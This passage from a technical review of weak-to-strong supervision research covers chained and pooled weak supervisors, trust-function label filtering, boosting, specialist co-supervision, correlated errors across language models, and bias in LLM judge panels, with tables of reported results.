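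This decline occurred even though the student's labels were more accurate than the weak model's. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to overconfidence. The student had sometimes rejected correct weak labels, and they argue that training the student on its own answers reinforces its existing predictions and narrows the range of its training data.

Another, simpler explanation is that the second copy knows only what the first knows, so it has no extra knowledge to correct the first one's mistakes. It can also imitate those mistakes easily, since an identical model made them. However many errors a smaller model makes, they are less likely to match what the student would have said anyway. This fits Li and Cai's result that the most accurate labels don't always produce the best student.

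Zhou and colleagues also trained students on only the weak labels that were correct. This gave the best results, and performance fell as they put wrong labels back in. But they needed the correct answers to sort the labels.

### Predicting which labels are right

*Trust Functions*, by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, replaces that check with a prediction. It uses the teacher's hidden state, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent the text it has processed so far. Earlier research found that hidden states can indicate whether an answer is right, even when the model's stated confidence is misleading.

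The method has five steps.

1. The teacher answers questions with known answers, and the researchers mark each response right or wrong.
2. They record the teacher's hidden state at the end of each response, taken from the model's last layer.
3. They train a small neural network, the trust function, to predict from the hidden state whether the response is right. Its output is a trust score between 0 and 1.
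4. The teacher labels a large pool of questions without known answers. The trust function scores every label, and the researchers keep those with the highest scores.
5. The student trains on the labels that remain.

In a chain, the student then becomes the next teacher. Different models represent text differently, so the researchers train a new trust function for each teacher and repeat the process.

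Their first chess teacher was Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The pretrained version often failed to write a valid move, so they briefly trained it on 10,000 correctly labelled puzzles. Even then it solved only 6.9% of the test puzzles. Yet about 95% of the 50,000 labels that the trust function selected were correct.

The filter works by discarding most of the teacher's labels. In a related chess test, only 16% of the pool passed a cut-off chosen to keep the proportion of wrong labels below 10%. The method therefore needs far more unlabelled questions than the student will train on.

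Training the filter also requires enough correct answers. A trust function trained on 100 chess puzzles scored a right label from the teacher above a wrong one 76% of the time. This rose to 84% with 1,000 puzzles, 89% with 10,000 and 96% with 50,000. The figure fell from 96% to 74% when the trust function used the hidden state from just before the teacher answered instead of just after. Much of the useful information therefore concerns the particular answer, not just how hard the question is.

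### Results of the filtered chain

Uzunoğlu and colleagues ran their chain on chess, starting with Qwen3-0.6B and ending with Qwen3-14B. Each student trained on 50,000 puzzles. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles each student solved, with model sizes in billions of parameters (B).

| Supervision | 4B student | 8B student | 14B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct from the 0.6B teacher, unfiltered | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
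| Chain, unfiltered | 30.1 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| Direct from the 0.6B teacher, filtered | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Direct from an 8B teacher, filtered | – | – | 46.1 |
| Chain, filtered | 36.9 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| Correct labels | 36.2 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

For the 14B student, chaining alone added 1.0 percentage point, filtering alone added 6.0, and the two together added 10.1, so chaining helped much more when the labels were filtered. With filtering, chaining's lead over direct supervision also grew along the chain, from 1.5 points to 2.1 and then 4.1. Without filtering, the lead showed no such trend, at 3.1, 0.5 and 1.0 points.

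One possible reason is that a better teacher solves harder puzzles. A filter can keep those solutions and give the next student a wider range of correct examples. Without a filter, the student also trains on all the teacher's wrong answers. The researchers didn't test this explanation directly.

A developer could get much of the benefit without a chain by starting with a stronger teacher. When the 8B model labelled puzzles directly for the 14B model, with filtering, the student scored 46.1%, only 2.1 points below the full chain. But if the first teacher stands for a person supervising a superhuman model, no stronger teacher is available, and the filtered chain should be compared with filtered supervision from the 0.6B model.

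Direct supervision left less room for improvement here than in the 2023 chess experiments, which may explain why the plain chain's small gain seems to conflict with those results. Direct supervision already had a PGR of about 0.94 for the 14B student, whereas the smallest supervisors in the 2023 experiments had a PGR near zero.

This high PGR is odd, because most of the unfiltered labels were wrong. The pretrained students probably already knew a good deal of chess, but all scored 0% before training because they didn't produce moves in the required format. Even a label with a bad move can teach a student that format, so PGR in this experiment may partly measure how well the student learned it.

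### Why the student beat correct labels

The filtered chain finished 8.2 percentage points above a 14B model trained on correct labels. However, the comparison model trained on 50,000 randomly chosen puzzles, while the chain's students trained on puzzles selected by the filter. Because the puzzles differed as well as the labels, the result doesn't show that wrong labels are better than right ones.

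Uzunoğlu and colleagues separated these effects for students supervised directly by the 0.6B teacher.

| Puzzles | Labels | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Correct | 23.0 | 36.2 | 37.0 | 40.0 |
| Random | Teacher's | 22.1 | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Same difficulty as the filtered ones | Teacher's | 24.8 | 29.7 | 32.7 | 35.9 |
| Filtered | Teacher's | 25.4 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
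| Filtered | Correct | 24.8 | 35.3 | 36.2 | 43.6 |

For the 14B student, the choice of puzzles explains most of the advantage. With correct labels, the filtered puzzles gave 43.6% and random ones gave 40.0%. The result is less clear for the 4B and 8B students, which did slightly worse with correct labels when trained on the filtered puzzles than on random ones.

The filter tends to keep easy puzzles, which might itself help the students learn. To test this, the researchers picked puzzles with the same spread of difficulty but didn't select for correct labels. This helped the 1.7B and 4B students, but not the larger ones, so easier puzzles can't explain the 14B result.

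The dataset accepts a single best move for each position, but a position may have several. The researchers used the chess program Stockfish to check the selected teacher moves that the dataset marked as wrong, and many were at least as strong as the official answer. Replacing them with the official moves lowered every student's score by 0.1 to 1.8 points. Since these moves made up less than 5% of the labels, they account for only a small part of the 14B student's advantage.

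The filtered examples tended to push the student's internal representations in similar directions during training. The researchers suggest that this makes learning more stable. They measured the pattern but didn't change it on its own, so it may accompany the better results without causing them.

The score with correct labels is also a poor estimate of a model's best possible score. In another test, a 4B student trained on 25,000 correctly labelled puzzles solved 38.7%, more than the same model solved after training on 50,000. Small differences between the students may therefore depend on details of training. The filtered chain's lead of 8.2 points is harder to explain this way.

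The advantage didn't appear in every model family. With OLMo2 models, a 13B student scored 41.5% on chess with filtered labels from a 1B teacher and 54.5% with correct labels. The paper reports results for the chain only with Qwen3, so it's unclear whether a chain would close that gap.

### The correct answers behind the filter

Unlike a plain chain, the filtered chain uses correct answers at every step, because each new trust function needs labelled examples. The student never trains on these examples, but they help determine what it trains on. The chain therefore gets something like the repeated correction that a program supplied in the 2018 amplification experiments, so the results don't show that a chain can improve this much from weak supervision alone.

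The chess experiment doesn't show that the method reduces the need for correct labels either. Its most accurate filter used 50,000 labelled puzzles, as many as the comparison student trained on. The method would be more useful if developers could train the filter where correct answers are plentiful and apply it where they are scarce.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that this works when the type of task stays the same. A trust function trained on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, worked well on five other multiple-choice datasets. In mathematics, they trained the filter on one set of problems and used it to choose training examples from a harder set. About 69% of the teacher's answers that it selected were correct. An 8B student trained on this selection solved 26.6% of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Training with correct answers gave 27.4% and random selection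 gave 26.0%, so the filter contributed little in that case.

The filter barely worked when the type of task changed. A trust function trained on chess ranked right answers to multiple-choice questions above wrong ones only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The researchers tested the chain only on chess, because only that dataset was large enough to train several filters and students in succession. They trained the filters on the same kind of puzzles as the students. A chain meant for superhuman models would have a harder task, because people could supply correct answers only for questions they can check, and the filters would have to judge answers to questions people can't check. If a filter wrongly accepted some type of answer, the next model would learn that mistake and could pass it on when it became the teacher. If the weak supervisor is a person, the first link has another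 problem, because a person has no hidden state for a trust function to read.

The accuracy figures also don't show how many of the first teacher's mistakes the final student inherited. The final student, a 14B model, failed 51.8% of the test puzzles and the first teacher failed 93.1%, so at least 87% of the student's failures were on puzzles the teacher also got wrong. That much overlap would occur even if the student had inherited nothing. To detect inheritance, researchers would have to check whether the two models chose the same wrong moves more often than the first teacher and a student trained on correct labels did.

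## Training experiments with several weak supervisors

A pool avoids one weakness of a chain because no model has to learn from another weakly trained model. But the pool's supervisors need to make different mistakes. Researchers have tried averaging similar supervisors, training each new supervisor on the mistakes of earlier ones, sending each question to a specialist, and keeping only the labels on which two supervisors agree.

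If a student trained by a pool of weak supervisors outperforms a student trained by one, the extra supervisors helped. If it also outperforms the pool's own answers, training the student achieved more than using the pool directly. The gap between the student and the strong ceiling measures how much performance is still lost to wrong labels. Even a pool that does well on all three comparisons may be a poor use of computation, because one larger supervisor might have done better with the same amount.

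### Averaging similar models

Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested bagging with GPT-2 models in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*. They converted SciQ, a set of science exam questions, into yes-or-no questions about whether a given answer is correct.

Each copy of a model trained on 10,000 random draws, with repeats, from a set of 10,000 correctly labelled examples. The copies then labelled new examples together. Their joint accuracy rose with the number of copies but levelled off after about ten, as one would expect if their errors are correlated. The researchers also built a pool from 13 classifiers that each read a different layer of GPT2-medium. (Another way to make supervisors differ is to show each one a different debate, which a later section covers.)

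The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | GPT2-medium student | GPT2-large student | GPT2-XL student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT2-small | 66.1 | 65.9 | 67.6 | 68.2 |
| 17 GPT2-small | 68.9 | 67.8 | 68.8 | 68.2 |
| One GPT2-medium | 69.4 | – | 71.7 | 73.0 |
| 7 GPT2-medium | 71.4 | – | 72.7 | 73.8 |
| 13 layers of GPT2-medium | 71.9 | – | 72.1 | 73.1 |

Pooling GPT2-small helped the two smaller students by 1 to 2 points but did not help the largest. None of the three students beat the pool, so using the pool's votes directly would have worked slightly better than training a student. The students supervised by the seven GPT2-medium copies beat their pool by 1.3 and 2.4 points. Sang and colleagues list no strong ceiling beside these scores, so the scores don't show how much of the gap between the weak supervisors and that ceiling remained.

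Differences of about a point may be due to chance, since the test set had only 2,000 examples. In a second experiment with the same setup, a single GPT2-small scored 68.5%, compared with 66.1% in the first. That difference is almost as large as the gain from pooling 17 copies.

More accurate labels didn't always produce a better student. Labels from the 13 layers were slightly more accurate than those from the seven copies, but the students trained on them did slightly worse. The researchers also had a small Qwen chat model answer each question 11 times, with background knowledge from a stronger model, and combined the answers. This raised label accuracy from 74.9% to 76.8%, but student accuracy rose only from 84.8% to 85.1%. Repeated answers from one model probably share most of their errors, and a student can learn those errors.

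### Boosting

Boosting is meant to make supervisors differ. Sang and colleagues tried two versions on SciQ, with three rounds of GPT2-small. In AdaBoost, the standard version, the first model was right 68.5% of the time, the second 63.8% and the third only 52%, barely better than guessing. Together they reached 68.6%, and all three students did slightly worse than with a single supervisor. Gradient boosting, which trains each new model to reduce the error left by the previous ones combined, raised label accuracy to 69.5%. The GPT2-large student improved by 0.8 points, but GPT2-XL got worse by 0.6.

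The training records suggest that AdaBoost failed because the reweighted data consisted largely of difficult examples. After the first round, the models could hardly reduce their training loss on this data. The little they did learn came from a minority of unusual questions and did not help the student.

*EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2025) adapted AdaBoost to models that generate text. Such a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing from a vocabulary of many thousands. Ordinary AdaBoost gives one weight to each training example, whereas EnsemW2S gives one to every token of every answer so that it can concentrate on the part of an answer that the earlier models got wrong.

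1. All answer tokens in a correctly labelled training set start with equal weight. The researchers measure how often the pretrained model predicts the wrong token, and call this error rate *ε*₀.
2. They draw tokens at random in proportion to their weights, put them back into the sentences they came from, and train a new weak model, or expert, to predict only the drawn tokens.
3. They calculate the expert's error rate *ε*, counting each token by its weight. If *ε* is not below *ε*₀, they stop.
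4. The expert receives a voting weight, *α* = ln((1 − *ε*)/*ε*) + ln(*ε*₀/(1 − *ε*₀)).
5. The weight of every token that the expert got wrong is multiplied by *e* to the power *α*. The weights are then rescaled to add up to 1, and the next round begins.

If the pretrained model gets 80% of tokens wrong and the first expert 40%, *α* is about 1.79, and each token that the expert got wrong becomes six times as heavy relative to the others. If a second expert has a weighted error of 50%, its *α* is about 1.39. In ordinary AdaBoost, that second expert would get no vote because it is wrong half the time. That rule makes sense for yes-or-no questions but not for a choice among thousands of tokens. An existing version for many classes adds the logarithm of the number of classes to *α*, but with a large vocabulary this term is so big that all experts get nearly the same vote. Comparing each expert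 with the pretrained model avoids both problems.

To label a new question, every expert assigns a probability to each possible next token. The method multiplies these probabilities by the experts' voting weights, adds them up, rescales the result and draws a token from it. All experts then continue from that token. In the example, the first expert has 56% of the vote and the second 44%. If the first gives "copper" a probability of 0.5 and "zinc" 0.4, and the second gives them 0.2 and 0.7, the combined probabilities are about 0.37 and 0.53. "Zinc" is then more likely to be drawn, even though the expert with the larger vote gave "copper" the higher probability. For a multiple-choice question, the option that best fits the generated text becomes the label.

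The experts train on correct labels, so boosting focuses them on real mistakes rather than on a supervisor's wrong labels. Agrawal and colleagues also prove that the pool's training error shrinks exponentially with the number of experts, as long as each expert has a lower weighted error than the pretrained model. The proof assumes that tokens are independent, which they are not, and training error measures performance on questions that already have correct answers.

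### What boosting added for a 7B student

The main experiments used up to five Qwen2.5-3B experts and a Qwen2.5-7B student on three multiple-choice datasets: ARC (science exams), Quartz (questions about how one quantity affects another) and Math-MC (mathematics). In one setup, the experts trained on a random half of the questions and labelled the other half. In the other, they trained on easy questions and labelled hard ones, as people might have to do for a superhuman model.

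| Test | One expert | Pool | Student of one expert | Student of the pool | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 54.02 | 57.04 | 56.74 | 58.70 | 59.39 |
| Quartz | 81.25 | 85.20 | 84.95 | 88.10 | 88.78 |
| Math-MC | 61.74 | 64.00 | 62.90 | 65.00 | 65.87 |
| ARC, easy to hard | 43.00 | 45.76 | 45.39 | 46.67 | 51.19 |
| Quartz, easy to hard | 80.99 | 82.02 | 83.29 | 85.71 | 87.50 |
| Math-MC, easy to hard | 50.16 | about 54 | 55.86 | 59.74 | 60.91 |

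Compared with a single expert, the pool improved the student by 2, 3.2 and 2.1 points on the random splits. On the easy-to-hard splits, it added 1.28 points on ARC and 2.42 on Quartz. The paper's text reports a gain of 1.17 points on Math-MC, but that is the remaining gap to the ceiling, and the paper's scores imply a gain of 3.88. The main results also list 33% for the single expert on Math-MC, the same figure as for a separate test of college mathematics. The 50.16% shown here comes from an appendix, and the pool's score of about 54% is that figure plus the reported gain from boosting.

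The student beat the pool in all six tests. It came within a point of the ceiling on the random splits but fell 4.5 points short on hard ARC questions.

Hard ARC also shows why PGR can mislead when the supervisor changes. The student trained by a single expert recovered 29% of the gap between that expert and the ceiling. The pool's student scored higher but recovered only 17% of the gap between the pool and the ceiling, because the pool started closer to the ceiling than the single expert did. Measured from the single expert's score, the pool's student recovered 45%. A PGR for a pool therefore means little unless the researchers say which weak score they used as the baseline.

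The students had an advantage over those in the 2023 experiments, because they also trained on the experts' correctly labelled questions. A 7B model trained on those questions alone scored 56.04% on ARC, 83.47% on Quartz and 62.90% on Math-MC. Adding one expert's labels raised these scores by 0.7, 1.5 and 0 points, while adding the pool's labels raised them by 2.7, 4.6 and 2.1. The correct labels explain much of how close the students came to the ceiling, but most of the gain from weak labels came from using the pool instead of one expert.

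Agrawal and colleagues left out the correct labels in tests with older Pythia models on Quartz. With random splits, the pool's student did better on average in all 15 pairs of models, though several students scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. A 2.8-billion-parameter student improved from 55.7% to 59.0% with a pool of 410-million-parameter experts, still far below its ceiling of 73.4%. The pool's labels on the student's training questions were no more accurate than the single expert's (55.3% against 55.9%). The student may have gained because the pool's mistakes were harder to learn, which is possible under Li and Cai's formula, but averages over three runs aren't enough to establish this.

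The voting weights seem to matter. Five 3B experts with equal votes scored 1.3 to 5.4 points below a single expert on the random splits. The weights may not be the only cause, because the researchers used a validation set to choose the number of experts in the boosted pool but fixed it at five for the equal vote.

Results with ordinary AdaBoost conflict. Sang's team found no benefit on SciQ with GPT-2 models, but Agrawal and colleagues report an average improvement of 6.5% there with random splits, and one student scored above its ceiling. Choosing the number of rounds on validation data would have kept Agrawal's team from adding models as poor as the third in Sang's pool, which may explain part of the difference. When the experts learned from easy questions and labelled hard ones, the average improvement fell to 3%, and the smallest and largest models didn't benefit.

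### Sending each question to a specialist

Averaging fails when only one supervisor is right, because the others outweigh it. In *Co-Supervised Learning*, Liu and Alahi (2024) instead choose one specialist to label each example. They have no correct labels to show which specialist to trust, so they use the student model to choose.

Their method arranges the supervisors in levels. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the first level has one generalist. The second has two specialists that cover 500 classes each, the third has four that cover 250 each, and the fourth has eight that cover 125 each.

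1. The student trains on the generalist's labels.
2. Every specialist at the next level labels every image. Each image goes to the specialist whose answer is closest to the student's current prediction.
3. A separate copy of the student trains on each specialist's images. The method discards a label if this copy disagrees with the specialist, or if the main student disagrees with the copy. An answer among the other model's top three classes counts as agreement.
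4. The main student trains on the remaining labels, and the process repeats with the next level.

A student might recognise that a photograph shows a dog without knowing the breed. That is enough to choose the specialist on dogs, which can supply the breed. As the student improves, it should get better at choosing specialists.

The supervisors were specialist versions of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that Burns and colleagues had also used. The student was DINOv2, a much stronger vision model. If the right specialist labelled each image, every doubling of the number of specialists raised label accuracy by more than 5 percentage points. When the student chose which specialist to use, the gain was about two thirds as large.

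With eight specialists and the discarding step, PGR was more than 15 percentage points higher than with the generalist alone. On DomainNet, which contains images in several styles, such as sketches, paintings and photographs, six specialists raised PGR by 17 points when they labelled each image with a single class and by 14 when they gave probabilities. Discarding doubtful labels helped in every test. Specialists beat one generalist and brought the student closer to the ceiling, but these figures do not show whether the student beat the specialists' combined labels.

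DomainNet is a fairer test than ImageNet. On ImageNet, choosing the right one of eight specialists rules out 875 of the 1,000 classes, so part of the accuracy under perfect assignment comes from what the assignment reveals about the answer. DomainNet's specialists differ by image style, which reveals much less about what the image shows.

The method can also reinforce the student's own mistakes. Suppose the student mistakes a wolf for a husky, and different specialists cover the two classes. The image then goes to the dog specialist, which has no label for wolves. If that specialist also labels it "husky", the two labels will match and the method will keep the error. Both checks compare models that learned from the same chain of guesses, so they are better at removing isolated errors than shared ones.

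### Keeping only the labels that two supervisors agree on

Researchers can also use agreement to choose which questions a student trains on. Uzunoğlu and colleagues included this method as a baseline for their trust functions. Two weak teachers answered multiple-choice questions from five datasets, and the student trained only on questions where the teachers agreed. Every method used the same number of training examples.

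The table gives average accuracy. In the column for confident labels, a single teacher saw five worked examples in its prompt, and the student trained on the answers that teacher assigned the highest probability.

| Student | No training | Unselected labels | Agreed labels | Confident labels, one teacher | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 43.1 | 49.0 | 49.2 | 50.0 | 49.6 |
| OLMo2-7B | 65.1 | 69.3 | 70.9 | 72.0 | 73.8 |
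| OLMo2-13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 76.7 | 77.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52.6 | 59.2 | 59.7 | 61.8 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.1 | 74.0 | 74.1 | 74.4 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0 | 78.5 | 77.2 | 79.4 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.3 | 83.8 | 82.9 | 84.8 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 85.1 | 86.5 | 87.0 |

Agreement helped five students and hurt the three largest Qwen students. Recovery, measured from the untrained student's score, rose from 48.3% to 66.7% for OLMo2-7B but fell from 75.6% to 60.5% for Qwen3-4B. Comparing students with their teachers is uninformative here because most students were already more accurate than their teachers before training. All eight students scored 0.4 to 4.5 points lower than with correct labels.

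Keeping only the labels on which two teachers agree can discard many correct ones. Suppose each teacher is right on 60% of four-option questions, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. They agree on 41% of questions, and 87% of those labels are correct. But the filter also discards 40% of the first teacher's correct labels, because the second teacher got those questions wrong. These labels contain what only the first teacher knew, and such knowledge is often the reason for using two teachers.

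The filter doesn't remove errors that the teachers share. Suppose the teachers are still 60% accurate, but a common misconception gives them the same wrong answer on 10% of questions, and their errors on the other questions are independent. Only 75% of the agreed labels are then correct, and the misconception accounts for 19% of the student's training labels, almost double the 10% before filtering.

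These effects may explain the mixed results. The OLMo teacher was right only 43.1% of the time, and its two larger students learned little from unselected labels, so removing wrong labels helped a lot. The larger Qwen students recovered 76% to 87% of the possible gain without selection, so they had less to gain from cleaner labels and may have lost more from the missing questions. Trust functions, which can keep an answer that a second teacher would reject, brought Qwen3-4B to 80.0%, so selection itself wasn't the problem. Uzunoğlu and colleagues didn't test these explanations, and the quality of the second teacher would also affect the result.

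### A pool or one larger supervisor

A second teacher roughly doubles the compute needed for labelling, yet the single teacher's confident labels gave a better result for all eight students. The five worked examples in the single teacher's prompt needed correct answers, but providing them takes little work compared with running another model on every question.

None of the four studies deliberately compared, at equal cost, a student trained on a pool's labels with one trained on a larger supervisor's labels. The scores from Sang and colleagues and from Agrawal and colleagues still allow some rough comparisons of the supervisors. The table's figures for the 1.5B pools are upper limits, because they add the largest reported gain from boosting to a single model's score.

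| Dataset | Pool | Pool's accuracy | Larger supervisor | Its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 17 GPT2-small | 68.9 | One GPT2-medium | 69.4 |
| ARC | Boosted Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.0 at most | One Qwen2.5-3B | 54.0 |
| Quartz | Boosted Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78.2 at most | One Qwen2.5-3B | 81.3 |
| Math-MC | Boosted Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.4 at most | One Qwen2.5-3B | 61.7 |
| ARC | Boosted Qwen2.5-3B | 57.0 | One Qwen2.5-7B | 56.0 |
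| Quartz | Boosted Qwen2.5-3B | 85.2 | One Qwen2.5-7B | 83.5 |
| Math-MC | Boosted Qwen2.5-3B | 64.0 | One Qwen2.5-7B | 62.9 |

GPT2-medium is about three times the size of GPT2-small, so the pool of 17 GPT2-small models took nearly six times as much computation to run as the single GPT2-medium supervisor, and its labels were still slightly worse. The difference between their students was larger. GPT2-large reached 71.7% with the single supervisor and 68.8% with the pool, and GPT2-XL reached 73.0% and 68.2%.

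In the Qwen results, whether a pool beat the next larger model depended on how much accuracy the larger model added. Moving from 1.5B to 3B added 7 to 15 points, far more than any pool did. Moving from 3B to 7B added only 1 to 2 points, and the 3B pool beat the 7B model on all three datasets. On hard questions, the two were about level for ARC and Quartz. A pool of three or more 3B experts has more parameters than one 7B model, so it would take more compute to run. However, the 7B model could not serve as a weak supervisor in this experiment because it is the same size as the student.

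Compute is less of an obstacle for Liu and Alahi's specialists. They differ only in their last layer and can share the rest of AlexNet, so running eight takes little more compute than running one. A better-trained generalist might have needed even less. Liu and Alahi trained AlexNet's last layer for only one pass through the data, to keep the gap between supervisor and student large. In a separate test, they varied the supervisor's training time and found that PGR rose steadily with the supervisor's accuracy.

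If the supervisors stand for people, a developer may not have a more capable supervisor. The equivalent test would check whether several people who each label a question quickly produce better labels than the best of them working alone for the same total time.

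## Measurements of how often models make the same errors

Pooling gave mixed results in the training experiments, probably in part because the supervisors made many of the same mistakes. Researchers can measure this overlap without training a student by giving existing models the same questions and comparing their wrong answers. The overlap is large even between models from different companies, and it grows as models become more accurate.

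### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. Most of their data came from two public leaderboards that record models' answers to multiple-choice exam questions. Hugging Face's leaderboard had 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm had 71 models and 14,042 questions.

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer. On Helm this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if models picked among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Nearly every pair of models agreed more often than they would by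 chance.

Some of this agreement may come from questions that have one very tempting wrong option. Whatever the cause, it hurts a pool, because several votes for the same wrong answer can outvote the right one, while wrong votes spread over many options usually can't. But the measure doesn't show how many questions both models get wrong, so the 60% can't be used as the correlation in the formula for effective votes.

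Kim and colleagues used regression to find out which pairs of models agree most. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points and sharing a base architecture by about 8. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2 points, and accuracy mattered more. According to the regression, two models from different developers choose the same wrong answer about 52% of the time if both are one standard deviation less accurate than average, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate.

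The pattern also appeared outside exam questions, when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The correlation between two models' errors was typically about 0.65, and higher for pairs of more accurate models. Errors were measured against the researchers' own ratings, which are partly a matter of opinion.

### A similarity measure that adjusts for accuracy

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* introduces a measure called CAPA, which covers all questions instead of only those that both models get wrong. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if they were equally accurate but independent:

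similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 49% of questions and both would choose the same wrong option on another 3%, so they would agree on 52% by chance. If they actually agree on 76%, their similarity is (76 − 52)/(100 − 52), or 0.5. Independent models score 0, and models that agree less often than expected by chance score below 0.

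CAPA also uses the probabilities that models give to each option. For example, one model might give two options 51% and 49%, while another gives them 49% and 51%. These probabilities are almost identical, but comparing only the models' final answers would count them as disagreeing. CAPA counts them as agreeing about half the time.

The researchers applied the measure to 130 models from Hugging Face's leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on both sets of questions. Question difficulty explained little of this rise, which was steeper among models trained to follow instructions.

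If weaker models make less similar mistakes, as this trend suggests, a pool of weak supervisors may gain more from voting than a pool of frontier models would. But the comparisons were only between models of similar ability, so they don't show whether a weak supervisor's mistakes are becoming more like those of a much stronger student.

### Judges and the models they resemble

Shared errors also distort the scores that one model gives another. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model as the judge and treating its answers as the answer key for the rest. When another model gave the same wrong answer as the judge, the judge marked that answer correct.

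For example, suppose a judge is right on 80% of questions and a weaker model on 50%. They are both right on 45% and both wrong on 15%. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, the judge accepts the weaker model's wrong answers on 9% of all questions. It also rejects the weaker model's answers on the 5% of questions that only the weaker model got right. The weaker model therefore scores 54% instead of 50%.

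Judges overrated less accurate models in this way, especially those from the same developer or model family. They underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they marked correct answers as wrong when their own answer was wrong. A weak supervisor underrates a strong student for the same reason, and shared errors make the problem worse because the supervisor rewards the student for giving the same wrong answer.

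*Great Models Think Alike* tested nine models as judges, which decided without an answer key whether free-text answers from 39 models were right. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Much of this reflects accuracy, since accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges and also deserve higher scores. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

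A developer therefore can't remove this bias just by stopping models from judging their own work, because a different model may still favour answers that contain mistakes it would have made itself.

### Panels of nine and 32 judges

The nine judges in Kohli's study came from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They chose between pairs of answers and also did three language-inference tasks. In two (MNLI and SNLI), a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third (AlphaNLI), it picks the more plausible of two explanations for a change between two events. Each task had 1,000 questions, and the correct answer to each was the one most of 100 people had chosen.

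Kohli also simulated how accurate the panel would be if each judge kept its error rates at each level of difficulty but erred independently of the others. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 | 2.2 |
| SNLI | 77.7 | 84.2 | 91.7 | 2.4 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7 | 91.2 | 96.3 | 2.5 |
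| Choosing between two answers | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 | 2.0 |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by 0.2 points, which is within the noise. Its first five judges provided about 90% as many effective votes as all nine. If further judges were equally correlated, a panel of any size would provide at most 2.3 to 3.1 effective votes, depending on the task.

Comparing the panel with the best judge is a demanding test, because identifying that judge requires correct labels. On MNLI, the nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average, so the panel was 4.5 points more accurate than a judge chosen at random. A developer who can't tell which supervisor is best may therefore still gain from pooling.

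That developer could also trust unanimous verdicts too much. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the MNLI questions, and 29 of those answers were wrong. That 9% error rate is much lower than the panel's overall rate of 28%, but nine independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong.

Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce the overlap. On MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from two different families. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel to 1.9 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and the panel less accurate.

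The same calculation gives groups of human annotators 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, which suggests that people make more varied mistakes than these models do. But that estimate comes from drawing labels at random from each question's total, so it would miss any group of people who tend to make the same mistakes across questions. The human majority answer also defines what counts as correct.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) repeated the three language-inference tasks with a larger, newer panel that included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. The 32 judges were worth 2.0, 2.2 and 2.0 effective votes, slightly fewer than Kohli's nine judges on every task. The two panels contained different models, so this doesn't prove that newer models are more alike, but the panel with 23 more judges clearly wasn't more independent.

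People often disagree on these questions, so a developer may want the votes to show how opinion divides rather than which answer is most popular. The count depends on which of these the votes are used for. When Li and colleagues measured how closely the judges' votes matched the division among the 100 people, the 32 judges did about as well as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly chosen people. The counts were 4.2, 6.5 and 6.5 on a separate measure of how varied the judges' departures from human opinion were. This measure can be higher because judges can differ from one another in many ways while their average is still far from what people think.

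Choosing the right members helped more than adding new ones. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two of them. The best replacements made the panel 25% to 56% more varied by the second measure and 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate. They replaced judges ranked among the six most accurate with judges ranked 15th or lower. The strongest judges had duplicated each other's votes. But the researchers chose each panel from thousands of candidate panels and tested it on the same 1,000 questions, so the small gains in accuracy might disappear on new questions. Choosing panels this way also requires correct labels.

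### Small judges and discussion

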